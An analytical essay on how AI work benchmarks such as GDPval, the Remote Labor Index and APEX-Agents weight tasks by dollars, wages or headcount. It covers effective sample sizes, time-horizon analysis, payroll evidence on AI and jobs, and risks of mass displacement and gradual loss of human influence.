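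The agents' dollar shares are low mainly because a few very expensive projects account for much of the money, and an agent that completes only a handful of projects will usually miss them. An agent that completed six projects at the median price of $200 would have earned $1,200, or 0.8% of the total. Manus, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each completed projects whose average cost was above the median, so their low shares don't mean that they could do only cheap work.

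These results rest on two to six completed projects per agent. Six successes out of 240 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.9% to 5.4%, and four successes with 0.5% to 4.2%, so the ranking by count is uncertain. The ranking by dollars is more fragile, because one more success on a project worth over $322 would have put Grok 4 back ahead of GPT-5. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a different setup that gave it control of a graphical desktop, it completed two projects and earned $858, the same amount Grok 4 earned from five.

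The gap between the two measures may also have narrowed since then. Projects that take professionals longer generally cost more, and by July 2026 agents' success rates no longer fell with project length, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a score less precise, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose the tasks are a random sample of some larger body of work, and that their results are independent and all have the same variance, s². The variance of the weighted score is then

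s² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)²

A plain average of m tasks has a variance of s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would produce an equally precise score, called the effective sample size:

m = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For example, the ten freelance jobs from the invented economy, seven at $50 and three at $500, have an effective sample size of 1,850² / 767,500, or about 4.5. Weighting by these unequal prices reduces the effective sample size by more than half.

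The formula has a shorter version that doesn't require the individual weights. Let CV be the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The sum of the weights is n × mean, and the sum of their squares is n × (mean² + standard deviation²), so

m = n / (1 + CV²)

Patwardhan and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of GDPval's task values. In the full set of 1,320 tasks, the coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1,297 / 391, or 3.3. Weighting tasks by value therefore reduces the effective sample size to 1,320 / (1 + CV²), or about 110. In the public set of 220 tasks, the CV is 599 / 398, or 1.5, and the effective sample size is about 67.

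The standard deviation of prices in the Remote Labor Index is not available, but Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For an exactly log-normal distribution, 1 + CV² equals the square of the mean divided by the median. With a mean of $632.60 and a median of $200, that is about 10, so the 240 projects would have an effective sample size of about 24. This estimate depends on the log-normal assumption, but the $22,500 project alone keeps the effective sample size at or below about 36, however the rest of the money is divided.

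The table shows what this does to the margin of error, at 95% confidence, for an agent that succeeds half the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Effective sample size with dollar weights | Margin with equal weights | Margin with dollar weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 110 | ±3 points | ±9 points |
| GDPval, public set | 220 | 67 | ±7 points | ±12 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | about 24 | ±6 points | about ±20 points |

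With dollar weights, the full GDPval set would give a less precise score than the public set does with equal weights, even though the full set has six times as many tasks. Much of this is due to the most valuable task in the full set, which is worth $32,029, or 6% of the total. Removing it would make the dollar-weighted score more precise, raising the effective sample size from 110 to about 168.

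The margins for the smaller samples are probably too narrow because they rely on a standard approximation, the central limit theorem. This approximation can be misleading for benchmarks with only a few hundred questions, according to research by Bowyer and colleagues cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). An effective sample size of 24 is far smaller than a few hundred.

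This loss of precision matters when people use the score to judge an agent's ability on other freelance work, as they nearly always do. If they only want to know how much of the $143,991 an agent can earn, the 240 projects are the whole population, so there is no error from sampling projects, though scores can still vary between runs and between graders.

Equal weights can be the better choice even for estimating a dollar-weighted quantity. Suppose we want to know what share of work like GDPval's, measured by value, a model can do. For a model near 50%, the public set gives a standard error of 6.1 points with dollar weights and 3.4 points with equal weights. The equal-weight score estimates a slightly different share, but its smaller random error makes it closer on average to the true dollar-weighted share, unless the two shares differ by more than about 5 points.

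### How far could GDPval's scores move?

Calculating exactly how much weighting changes a model's score requires its results for each occupation. These are available for the Chinese model GLM 5.2, which scored 58% under both equal and wage-bill weights. Patwardhan and colleagues published their results by occupation only as a chart, so we have to estimate how much weighting could change the scores of the models they tested.

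Switching from equal to wage-bill weights would move about 35 percentage points of the total weight from the other five sectors to professional services, retail, health care and finance. If a model's win rate were 10 points higher in those four sectors than in the other five, its score would rise by about 3.5 points. For the score to change by 10 points, the win rates of the two groups would have to differ by almost 30 points. Differences within sectors could add to the change or offset it.

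The 2025 results suggest no such divide. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale. These three sectors make up 32% of the equal-weight score and about 33% of the wage bill, so the models' good results in them would count about as much under either method. But weighting by wages would shift weight from government to retail, where most of the wage bill belongs to general managers, so the result would depend heavily on five tasks for general managers.

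Moving from wage-bill to employment weights would probably change the score less. If win rates varied by 20 points across occupations and pay varied by half its mean, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between them would change the score by only 5 points, by the formula given earlier.

Weighting each task by its own dollar value could have a larger effect. The most expensive quarter of the public tasks accounts for at least 58% of the total value. In the 2025 tests, win rates were highest on tasks that take experts less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A task's value is the hours it takes times a wage, so dollar weights would probably have lowered every model's score.

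The effect of weighting is harder to bound for rankings than for scores, because two models can have different strengths. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists win rates by file type. For plain text deliverables, GPT-5 won 22% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.1 won 14%. Claude had the higher win rate in every other format, including 48% for PowerPoint files, and led overall. Weights that favored occupations whose work is mostly plain text could therefore have put GPT-5 first. If Claude led by 10 points in the other formats, for example, the two would tie when plain text made up 56% of the weight.

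Reweighting changed the order of two weaker models in the energy study by Zeinali and colleagues, which also uses GDPval's public tasks. With sectors weighted by GDP, Google's Gemma 4 31B produced about $41.50 of value per task and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B about $39.80. In the unweighted totals, GPT-OSS 120B must have produced more value than Gemma, because it used more energy and the study lists it among the models that no rival beats on both value and energy. The two models are too close for either order to mean much.

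### When rankings change

The clearest test of economic weights comes from the Chinese company Baidu. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored five models on 100 office tasks, such as editing documents, spreadsheets and slides. They paid people to do each task without AI and recorded how long it took. They also gave each task a price. About 20% of the prices came from practitioners who had outsourced similar work, and the rest were experts' estimates.

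Their weighted scores are on different scales from the plain one, so the table shows the time-weighted scores divided by the average time of 2.32 hours and the price-weighted scores divided by the average price of $6.86. This assumes that the published figures are averages of each task's score times its weight.

| | Equal weight | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempt | 27.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
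| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 11.2 |

GLM-5.2 ranks first with equal weights, third when tasks are weighted by price and fourth when they are weighted by time. Qwen3.7-Plus leads both weighted rankings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model with the best average isn't necessarily the one that captures the most valuable work. They are right, but the top three models are within a point of each other on the plain average, and with 100 tasks such small gaps could easily be due to chance. Weighting by price makes the results even less precise, with an effective sample size of about 55 if prices are log-normal. Humans lead the models by much more and stay ahead under every choice of weights.

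In other recent studies, too, changes of method mostly reorder models that were already close. Many of these studies measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, ignoring ties. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, combines nine measures into one score for each of 13 models. Using the median of the measures instead of the mean gives a tau of 0.974, which means that only one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how models adapt their style to a prompt, uses a score with four constants that its designers chose by judgment. The same four models ranked highest under every alternative they tried, but the order of the top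 three depended on the constants.

*DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models by the interactive dashboards they build. Counting every task equally left the order unchanged, while counting every topic equally swapped two models whose margins of error overlapped. The number of tasks mattered more. Rankings based on random samples of 25 of the 120 tasks had an average tau of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.945 for samples of 100. Heavily unequal weights act much like using fewer tasks, so part of the change they cause in a ranking is noise.

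*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares model rankings on full benchmarks with rankings on only the questions that don't particularly favor one family of models. Removing the other questions reversed only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families. Among near-ties, however, reversals in four of the five benchmarks were 14 to 24 percentage points more common than when questions were removed at random.

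Most of these studies change the weights far less than an economic benchmark would. The covariance formula from earlier explains why that matters. In terms of the coefficient of variation, it becomes

weighted score − equal-weight score = r × spread of results × CV of the weights

where r is the correlation between weights and results. When the weights are nearly equal, CV is small and the score hardly moves. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), for example, rates occupations by how well AI could learn their tasks. Weighting the tasks within each occupation by O\*NET's importance ratings gave results that correlated at 0.9995 with the unweighted ones. Those ratings run from 1 to 5, so a task rated 4 counts only a third more than a task rated 3.

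Dollar values vary much more. If a model succeeds on half of GDPval's public tasks, its results have a standard deviation of 50 points. The tasks' dollar values have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1.5, so with a correlation of just 0.1 between value and success, weighting by value would change the score by 0.1 × 50 × 1.5, or 7.5 points. In the full set, where the CV is 3.3, the change would be more than 16 points. The Remote Labor Index is more extreme still. If its prices are log-normal, a correlation of only about −0.03 between price and success would explain why Manus's share of the money was less than half its share of the projects.

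### Equal weighting is also a value judgment

Critics of equal weighting can point out that it is no more neutral than the alternatives, because designers who use it to avoid ranking occupations still give them all the same importance. GDPval's headline score, for example, counts concierges as much as registered nurses, which few would defend as a description of the economy or as an ethical position. Designers may also have already judged importance when they chose the tasks. GDPval used wages to pick its occupations, while JobBench selected work that people want to hand over, because its designers object to judging AI at work mainly by the value of what it could replace.

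Under equal weights, a type of work counts for more if the classification divides it into more occupations. In GDPval, OpenAI lists two kinds of wholesale and manufacturing sales representative, those who sell technical and scientific products and those who sell other products, but treats software developers as a single occupation, whatever they build. Sales representatives therefore supply ten public tasks and 4.5% of the score, while software developers supply five tasks and 2.3%. Weighting by total wages would give developers about 8%.

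A benchmark could weight work activities instead of occupations. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that an occupation's name covers too many kinds of work to show what a benchmark tests. Compiling a table of figures, for example, might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. Hua and colleagues grouped O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities that occur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. They propose these as labels for describing benchmarks, but a designer could also give each activity equal weight. The score would then depend on how the activities are divided. Hua and colleagues divided them using a clustering program and human review, and a different number of clusters would give different weights.

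Even with the categories fixed, equal weighting can apply to tasks or to categories. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so averaging over tasks or over occupations gives the same score. The Remote Labor Index has uneven numbers of projects in its 23 categories. Its automation rate weights projects equally, which gives video and 3D modeling more influence than categories with only a few projects. Averaging within each category first would weight the categories equally, but a single project in a small category could then count as much as a dozen in a large one.

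No formula can settle which method is right. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Better rules are possible when the rankings follow certain patterns, but a benchmark's designers can't assume that theirs do. Averages avoid the theorem because they use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. But they assume that 10 points in accounting can make up for 10 points in nursing, which a hospital choosing a model would reject.

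*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a related problem with LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The site gives each model a single quality score, which can hide differences in preference between large groups of users. The paper argues for leaderboards that represent these groups fairly. For work benchmarks, the equivalent would be a separate ranking for each kind of employer, and a hospital and an accounting firm might then see different models at the top.

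One practical advantage of equal weights is that readers can easily undo them. Anyone with the results for each occupation can reweight them by wages, headcounts or their own priorities.

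## Whether pay tracks how hard a task is for an AI agent

A dollar-weighted score measures capability only if better-paid tasks are harder for AI. If they aren't, an agent that earns $100,000 on a benchmark has done more valuable work than one that earns $50,000 for completing the same number of tasks, but not more difficult work.

A task's price is the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly rate, so price could track difficulty for AI if longer tasks are harder or if work with a higher hourly rate is harder.

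A task can pay more because it takes longer or because its hourly rate is higher, and both kinds of task are plausibly harder for an AI agent. A long task has more steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. High hourly rates often go to work that takes people years to learn, and some of that work may be hard for AI too.

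But hourly rates also depend on things that make no difference to an AI. A rare skill pays well even if software can easily copy it. A license lets a lawyer charge a high rate for filling in a standard form. A designer in Zurich charges more than an equally good one in Manila, and workers with a strong union can bargain for higher pay. Tedious work can also cost a lot in total because it takes a person so long. Typing up 5,000 receipts might take two weeks, though no single receipt is difficult.

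### The price of an hour

Dividing the average price of a task by the average time it takes a person gives the price of an hour in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average price and time | Price of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, means | $632.60, 28.9 hours | $22 |
| Remote Labor Index, medians | $200, 11.5 hours | $17 |
| GDPval, public set, summary statistics | $398.46, 9.49 hours | $42 |
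| GDPval, public set, cost analysis | $361, 404 minutes | $54 |
| GDPval, full set | $391.44, 8.63 hours | $45 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | $6.86, 2.32 hours | $3 |

There are two rates for GDPval because Patwardhan and colleagues give two sets of averages for the same 220 public tasks. At either rate, an hour of human work counts at least about twice as much in GDPval as in the Remote Labor Index, and at least 14 times as much as in Baidu's office benchmark. Location probably explains much of the difference, since GDPval uses US wages and Upwork's freelancers compete worldwide.

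How a benchmark prices labor can also affect how much weight its tasks get. *AlphaEval* (2026), another agent benchmark, multiplies US wages by 1.3 to include benefits such as health insurance, and uses Beijing salaries for Chinese jobs. Multiplying every wage by the same factor gives a benchmark's tasks more weight only if someone pools them with tasks from a benchmark that excludes benefits.

AI agents have not scored lowest on the work with the highest hourly pay. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the best scores in February on three benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The best score was 74% on GDPval, including ties, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that pay much less per hour. The third benchmark, APEX-Agents, has tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. Brand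 and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which implies over $300 an hour. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, far above the 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

This is weak evidence, because the benchmarks also differ in the kind of work, the length of the tasks and the grading. The $300 is also what a client might pay a law firm, while the mean wage for lawyers is about $89 an hour in the May 2025 OEWS figures. Using client prices instead of wages could therefore more than triple the weight of the same work.

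### Longer tasks and time horizons

Models' win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer. Within an occupation, a task's price adds no further evidence, because every hour is valued at the same median wage. If that wage is $40 an hour, a chart of win rates by price is the same as a chart by length, with each hour relabeled as $40.

Many researchers summarize AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, a method called time-horizon analysis. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, popularized it with tasks mostly from software and research. Researchers first record how long each task takes a person, then fit a curve to the model's results:

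chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ T))

Here T is the human completion time, a sets the height of the curve, and b is its slope, which is negative if longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, where log₁₀ T = −a / b. Researchers can calculate horizons for 80% or any other success rate the same way.

Time-horizon analysis works only if agents' success rates fall clearly as tasks take people longer. In its July 2026 update on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with human completion time, and concluded that the analysis does not fit the benchmark. The agents still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. In other areas, such as digital art and coding, they finished some work in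 minutes that would take a person hours.

There are too few successes to show with much confidence that the success rate stays flat as projects get longer. Completion times are available for 84% of the projects, or about 200. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of all projects, so if those 200 were split by length into four equal groups, each would average about eight successes out of 50. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 8% to 29%, so a mild decline could go unnoticed, though a steep one probably would not.

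*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found something in between. Experienced workers rated answers from 41 language models on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The average success rate was 60%, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered it by only 6.6 percentage points.

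In the formula, their slope is −0.27, compared with −1.08 for METR's data. If a model succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it would succeed on 25% of ten-hour tasks with METR's slope and 43% with the flatter one.

With such a flat curve, a small change in success rates moves the time horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues' curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours. Raising success by five percentage points at that length would move the crossing to about 550 hours, while the same gain on METR's slope would lengthen the horizon by only half. In Mertens and colleagues' estimates, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates. If the curve is flat or rising, as on the Remote Labor Index, there is no maximum task length to report.

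### Why the benchmarks disagree about length

The mix of trades may explain why an agent's overall success rate rises with job length. Suppose nearly all of a benchmark's short jobs are in music and nearly all of its long jobs are in coding. An agent completes 4% of the short music jobs and none of the long ones, and 50% of the short coding jobs and 30% of the long ones. It does worse on longer jobs in both trades, but its overall success rate is higher on long jobs because most of them are coding.

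Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When they compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope flattened to −0.17, so in their data, mixing occupations exaggerates the effect of length instead of hiding it. But they studied text tasks, and the mix of work could matter more on the Remote Labor Index, where an agent might be good at web pages and bad at music.

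The slope also varied by type of work. It was −0.29 for computer and mathematical tasks and −0.34 for architecture and engineering, but close to zero for health care practitioners and legal work. Mertens and colleagues suggest that slopes are steeper where later steps depend more on earlier ones. For example, an early design mistake can cause a program that takes 20 hours to write to fail, while mistakes have less chance to spread in a job made up of 20 separate one-hour pieces.

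The type of output may matter for a similar reason. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans toward multimedia. Brand and Burnham looked at the index's ten public projects and concluded that they take people so long because the work has many "fiddly details". For example, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations took 60 hours. Some of that time goes to manual adjustments that software can make quickly. When experts in GDPval preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. A longer assignment probably contains more instructions to miss.

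The choice of projects could also flatten the curve. If writing jobs are shorter than the average animation or architecture project, leaving them out of the Remote Labor Index removed easy successes among the short projects. Adding them back might produce a downward slope.

The benchmarks' results also come from different times. GDPval's results by task length are for models from 2025, while the Remote Labor Index results are for models from mid-2026 that had up to 24 hours per project. Newer models may cope better with long tasks, although Mertens and colleagues found that newer models had improved by about the same amount at every task length, at least up to August 2025.

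Their own study could understate the difficulty of long tasks because models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software. A task that takes a person 20 hours may produce much more than 700 words, so the study may not have tested the parts where an agent is most likely to go wrong.

### Prices within one trade

On the Remote Labor Index, a project's price mostly reflects how long it takes. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of price and completion time, so completion time accounts for about 62% of the variation in log prices. Agents didn't do worse on longer projects, so price could track difficulty for agents only through the remaining variation, which is mainly differences in hourly rates. The true link between price and time may be weaker, because the same freelancers reported both and some may have calculated one from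 the other.

The evidence that expensive tasks are harder is better within a single trade. In SWE-Lancer's corrected results, the coding jobs that the browsing version of o3 solved paid about $700 on average, compared with about $1,270 for those it failed. The gap was only slight in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier coding results. Expensify raised its offer when nobody solved a job, so a high price often meant that freelancers had found the job hard or unattractive.

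Office work shows a similar pattern. On Baidu's 100 tasks, weighting by price instead of equally lowers the five models' scores by 11% to 24%, so the models did worse on expensive tasks. The score for the best human attempts falls by 24%, so those tasks were hard for people too. However, most of the prices are estimates by experts, whom Zhou and colleagues asked to consider the occupation, typical pay and the complexity of the task. The link between price and difficulty may therefore partly reflect the experts' judgments of difficulty.

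### Wages across occupations

The evidence is mixed on whether tasks in better-paid occupations are harder for AI models. In Mertens and colleagues' results, models did worst on legal tasks, succeeding on 49.8%. They succeeded on 55.6% of computer and mathematical tasks and 56.0% of management tasks, compared with 68.0% in health care support, which is lower-paid. But the success rate for health care practitioners, who earn $108,700 on average, was 64.9%, almost the same as the 64.8% for food preparation and serving, whose largest occupation pays $32,150.

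Length may explain part of the pattern. The computer tasks took people 20.2 hours on average and the health care support tasks 1.3 hours. Based on how success fell with task length across the whole study, that difference would account for about 8 points of the 12-point gap in success between the two groups. Length doesn't explain the low success rate in law, where longer tasks were no harder than short ones. Lawyers may be stricter about which answers they would accept without edits.

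A more basic problem with these comparisons is that a wage pays for a whole job. The study's food preparation tasks cover only the parts that involve text, such as written plans and records, not cooking or serving. A cook's wage doesn't measure how hard it is to write a menu, and a surgeon's doesn't measure how hard it is to write a discharge note.

By contrast, models were slightly more accurate in better-paid occupations on a test of professional knowledge. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) asked 15 models 480 multiple-choice questions about the rules and guidelines of 116 occupations, without web access. The correlation between pay and accuracy was 0.22, but it disappeared (−0.02) when larger occupations counted for more. Weighting by total wages raised the three best models' scores by 4 to 5 points and left their order unchanged.

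The best models answered about 80% of questions on health care practitioners correctly, but only around 40% on office and administrative support. GPT-5.4 got every question wrong for both actuaries and lower-paid sheet metal workers, so pay doesn't explain the extremes either. Each occupation had only about four questions, so these results are partly due to chance. The questions also test knowledge rather than the ability to do the work, and an agent that knows a safety limit may still be unable to write the safety plan.

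Studies of where people use AI, or could use it, don't find a simple relationship with pay. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), median pay rises with an occupation's exposure to language models up to a peak of $75,302, then falls to $54,510 in the most exposed group. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures adoption using agent settings in public GitHub code. Better-paid occupations adopt agents more, except among those that require the most education, where the relationship reverses. Neither study measures whether the AI succeeds at the work.

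A designer who wants harder tasks to count for more could weight them by difficulty ratings instead of prices. In GDPval, experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Weighting by these ratings would make the hardest public task count five times as much as the easiest, whereas weighting by dollar value makes the most expensive count 327 times as much as the cheapest. But the ratings describe difficulty for people, so a skilled musician might give a low rating to a transcription that no agent could complete.

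## What dollar-weighted scores say about the economy and economy-wide risks

Pay is an unreliable guide to how hard work is for an AI, so the case for dollar weights depends on whether they help answer economic questions. A dollar-weighted score of 80% would mean that AI could take over 80% of paid work only if the benchmark's tasks added up to whole jobs. Even then, employers would have to choose to use the AI.

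### Tasks and jobs

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in February 2026 and concluded that high scores would mean people can delegate more tasks to AI, but would not show that AI can replace them. In all three benchmarks, the AI gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Real assignments often change after work begins, for example when a client reacts to a first draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the information the task requires. Freelancers often work with only that information, but an employee has to find the right file among hundreds and know the company's policies.

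APEX-Agents is closer to office work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one of them playing the client. Each project left an average of 166 files. The benchmark's 480 tasks use these files, and the agent has to work out which ones matter. In 422 of the tasks, though, the agent only has to reply with a message, which may be a single financial ratio. The experts also tried their tasks on leading models and revised the tasks to be harder, so low scores partly reflect how they wrote the tasks.

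Vidgen and colleagues also asked 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their working time. They spent only 47% of it on the core activities of their profession, and the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. O\*NET lacks this kind of information, which allows a rough correction to wage-bill weights. US lawyers together earn about $140 billion a year. If they all divided their time like the people in the survey, about $66 billion of that would pay for core activities. An agent that could do 80% of those activities could do $53 billion worth of work, or 38% of the lawyers' wage bill.

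An employer also needs to know whether an agent succeeds every time. In the first APEX-Agents results, GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model completed more than 13.4% in all eight. Someone has to check the work of an agent that succeeds only sometimes. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

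### High scores and few lost jobs

In February 2026, the best scores ranged from 4% on the Remote Labor Index to 74% on GDPval. If 74% had been the share of office jobs that AI was about to take, the losses would probably have started to show in employment data.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in the records of the payroll company ADP and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. Employment in these firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

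Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Since 0.89 / 1.10 is 0.81, young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

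Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these figures don't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Remote work is another possible explanation. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler on 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. In their analysis, AI's effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they separate it from the effect of working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work and still found a gap, so the question remains open.

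In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations between November 2022 and December 2025. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a later study by the same agency. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while workers there leave or lose their jobs no more often than others. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019. Both findings can be true because most people counted in total employment already have a job and keep it, so a hiring slowdown takes a long time to affect the total.

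Benchmark points do not convert into jobs at a fixed rate. GDPval's best published score rose by 37 points between September 2025 and April 2026. Over roughly the same period, the shortfall for young workers grew by four points, and experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. However, the payroll data end in June 2026, when the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. That result had risen to 41.3% by November, so the payroll data cannot show what employers will do with agents that good.

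APEX-Agents scores have risen too, but the later figures are not directly comparable. February's best score, 30%, fits the paper's measure, which is the share of tasks in which an agent meets every requirement. Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, now ranks agents by the average share of requirements they meet, which gives credit for partly finished work. In the paper, Gemini 3 Flash met every requirement in 24.0% of tasks and met 39.5% of requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in law (67.9%) and consulting (67.3%), and Claude Fable 5.1 leads in banking (55.7%).

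### What a score can't show about adoption

Employers may use AI for much less work than it can do. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–2025, and that about 6% of those, or roughly 0.7% of all businesses, had cut jobs because of it. They point out that cost, law and institutional rules can stop an employer from replacing people even when the technology works. According to polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

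When employers adopt AI, the effect on jobs depends on demand. Suppose 100 designers make 1,000 logos a month, and AI halves the time each logo takes. If lower prices lead clients to order 2,000 logos, all 100 designers keep their jobs. If orders rise only to 1,200, the work needs 60 designers. The AI has the same ability in both cases, so it would get the same benchmark score. Changing the weights wouldn't show how many logos clients will order, because weights only determine how much each kind of work counts toward the score.

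Dollar-weighted scores are therefore better for estimating how much could change in the economy than for forecasting what will change. An upper limit is still useful for assessing risks that depend on how much paid work AI can do.

### Mass displacement

The argument for expecting mass job losses is that AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work at once, which would leave displaced office workers with few other jobs to move into. Earlier machines, such as the loom and the calculator, each took over one narrow task, and people moved to work the machine couldn't do. Companies can also copy software far more quickly than they can train people. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows how quickly AI can take on more kinds of work.

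Skeptics can reply that the benchmarks cover only the parts of jobs that fit into a written assignment. If those parts take up half of a profession's time, AI could master all of them and the people in that profession could keep their jobs, with more time for clients and colleagues. So far, the payroll data support the skeptics. But employers might instead keep half as many people to do the remaining work. The skeptics' argument also weakens if agents learn to handle meetings and messages.

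Which weight fits depends on the harm in question. For lost income, it is the wage bill. By Hulten's theorem, total wages are the right weight for employers' savings, and when an employer saves by cutting staff, the saving is the pay those workers lose. But displaced workers often find other jobs, so their actual loss is smaller:

lost income = number of displaced workers × (old pay − new pay)

If 1,000 lawyers earning the US average for lawyers of $185,840 moved to jobs paying the national average of $69,770, they would lose $116 million a year, not their full pay of $186 million. The loss would be close to zero for 1,000 fast food workers who found similar jobs elsewhere. Weighting occupations by their total wages implicitly treats every worker's new pay as zero.

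Headcount is the right weight for estimating how many people need help, and it could give quite a different answer from dollar weighting. Mehdi and Frenette found that AI-exposed jobs in Canada are more likely to be well paid, full-time and permanent, and to come with a pension. If AI displaced people mainly from such jobs, the share of income lost would be larger than the share of people affected.

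Neither weight captures a hiring slowdown well. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 are aged 22 to 25. A 19% shortfall in that age group is 1,900 jobs, or less than 2% of the occupation. People who were never hired don't appear in the occupation's headcount or wage bill, and as the occupation shrinks, so does its weight in next year's score. A benchmark could avoid this by keeping the old weights, but researchers would still need payroll records to see that nearly all of the loss falls on one age group.

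### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose influence over their societies even if nobody went hungry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor. Workers spend much of that money, so companies make what people want. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on human soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did this work more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

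This can happen without any AI rebelling. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. The effects can also reinforce each other, as when companies use profits from automation to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds, moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. They compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens.

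One objection is that people's rights don't depend only on their economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have great political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and AI carries out much of the law. Retired people also live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their example can't settle the question. The two sides disagree about whether voting and property rights would last if governments needed almost nobody's labor, and no country has tested that.

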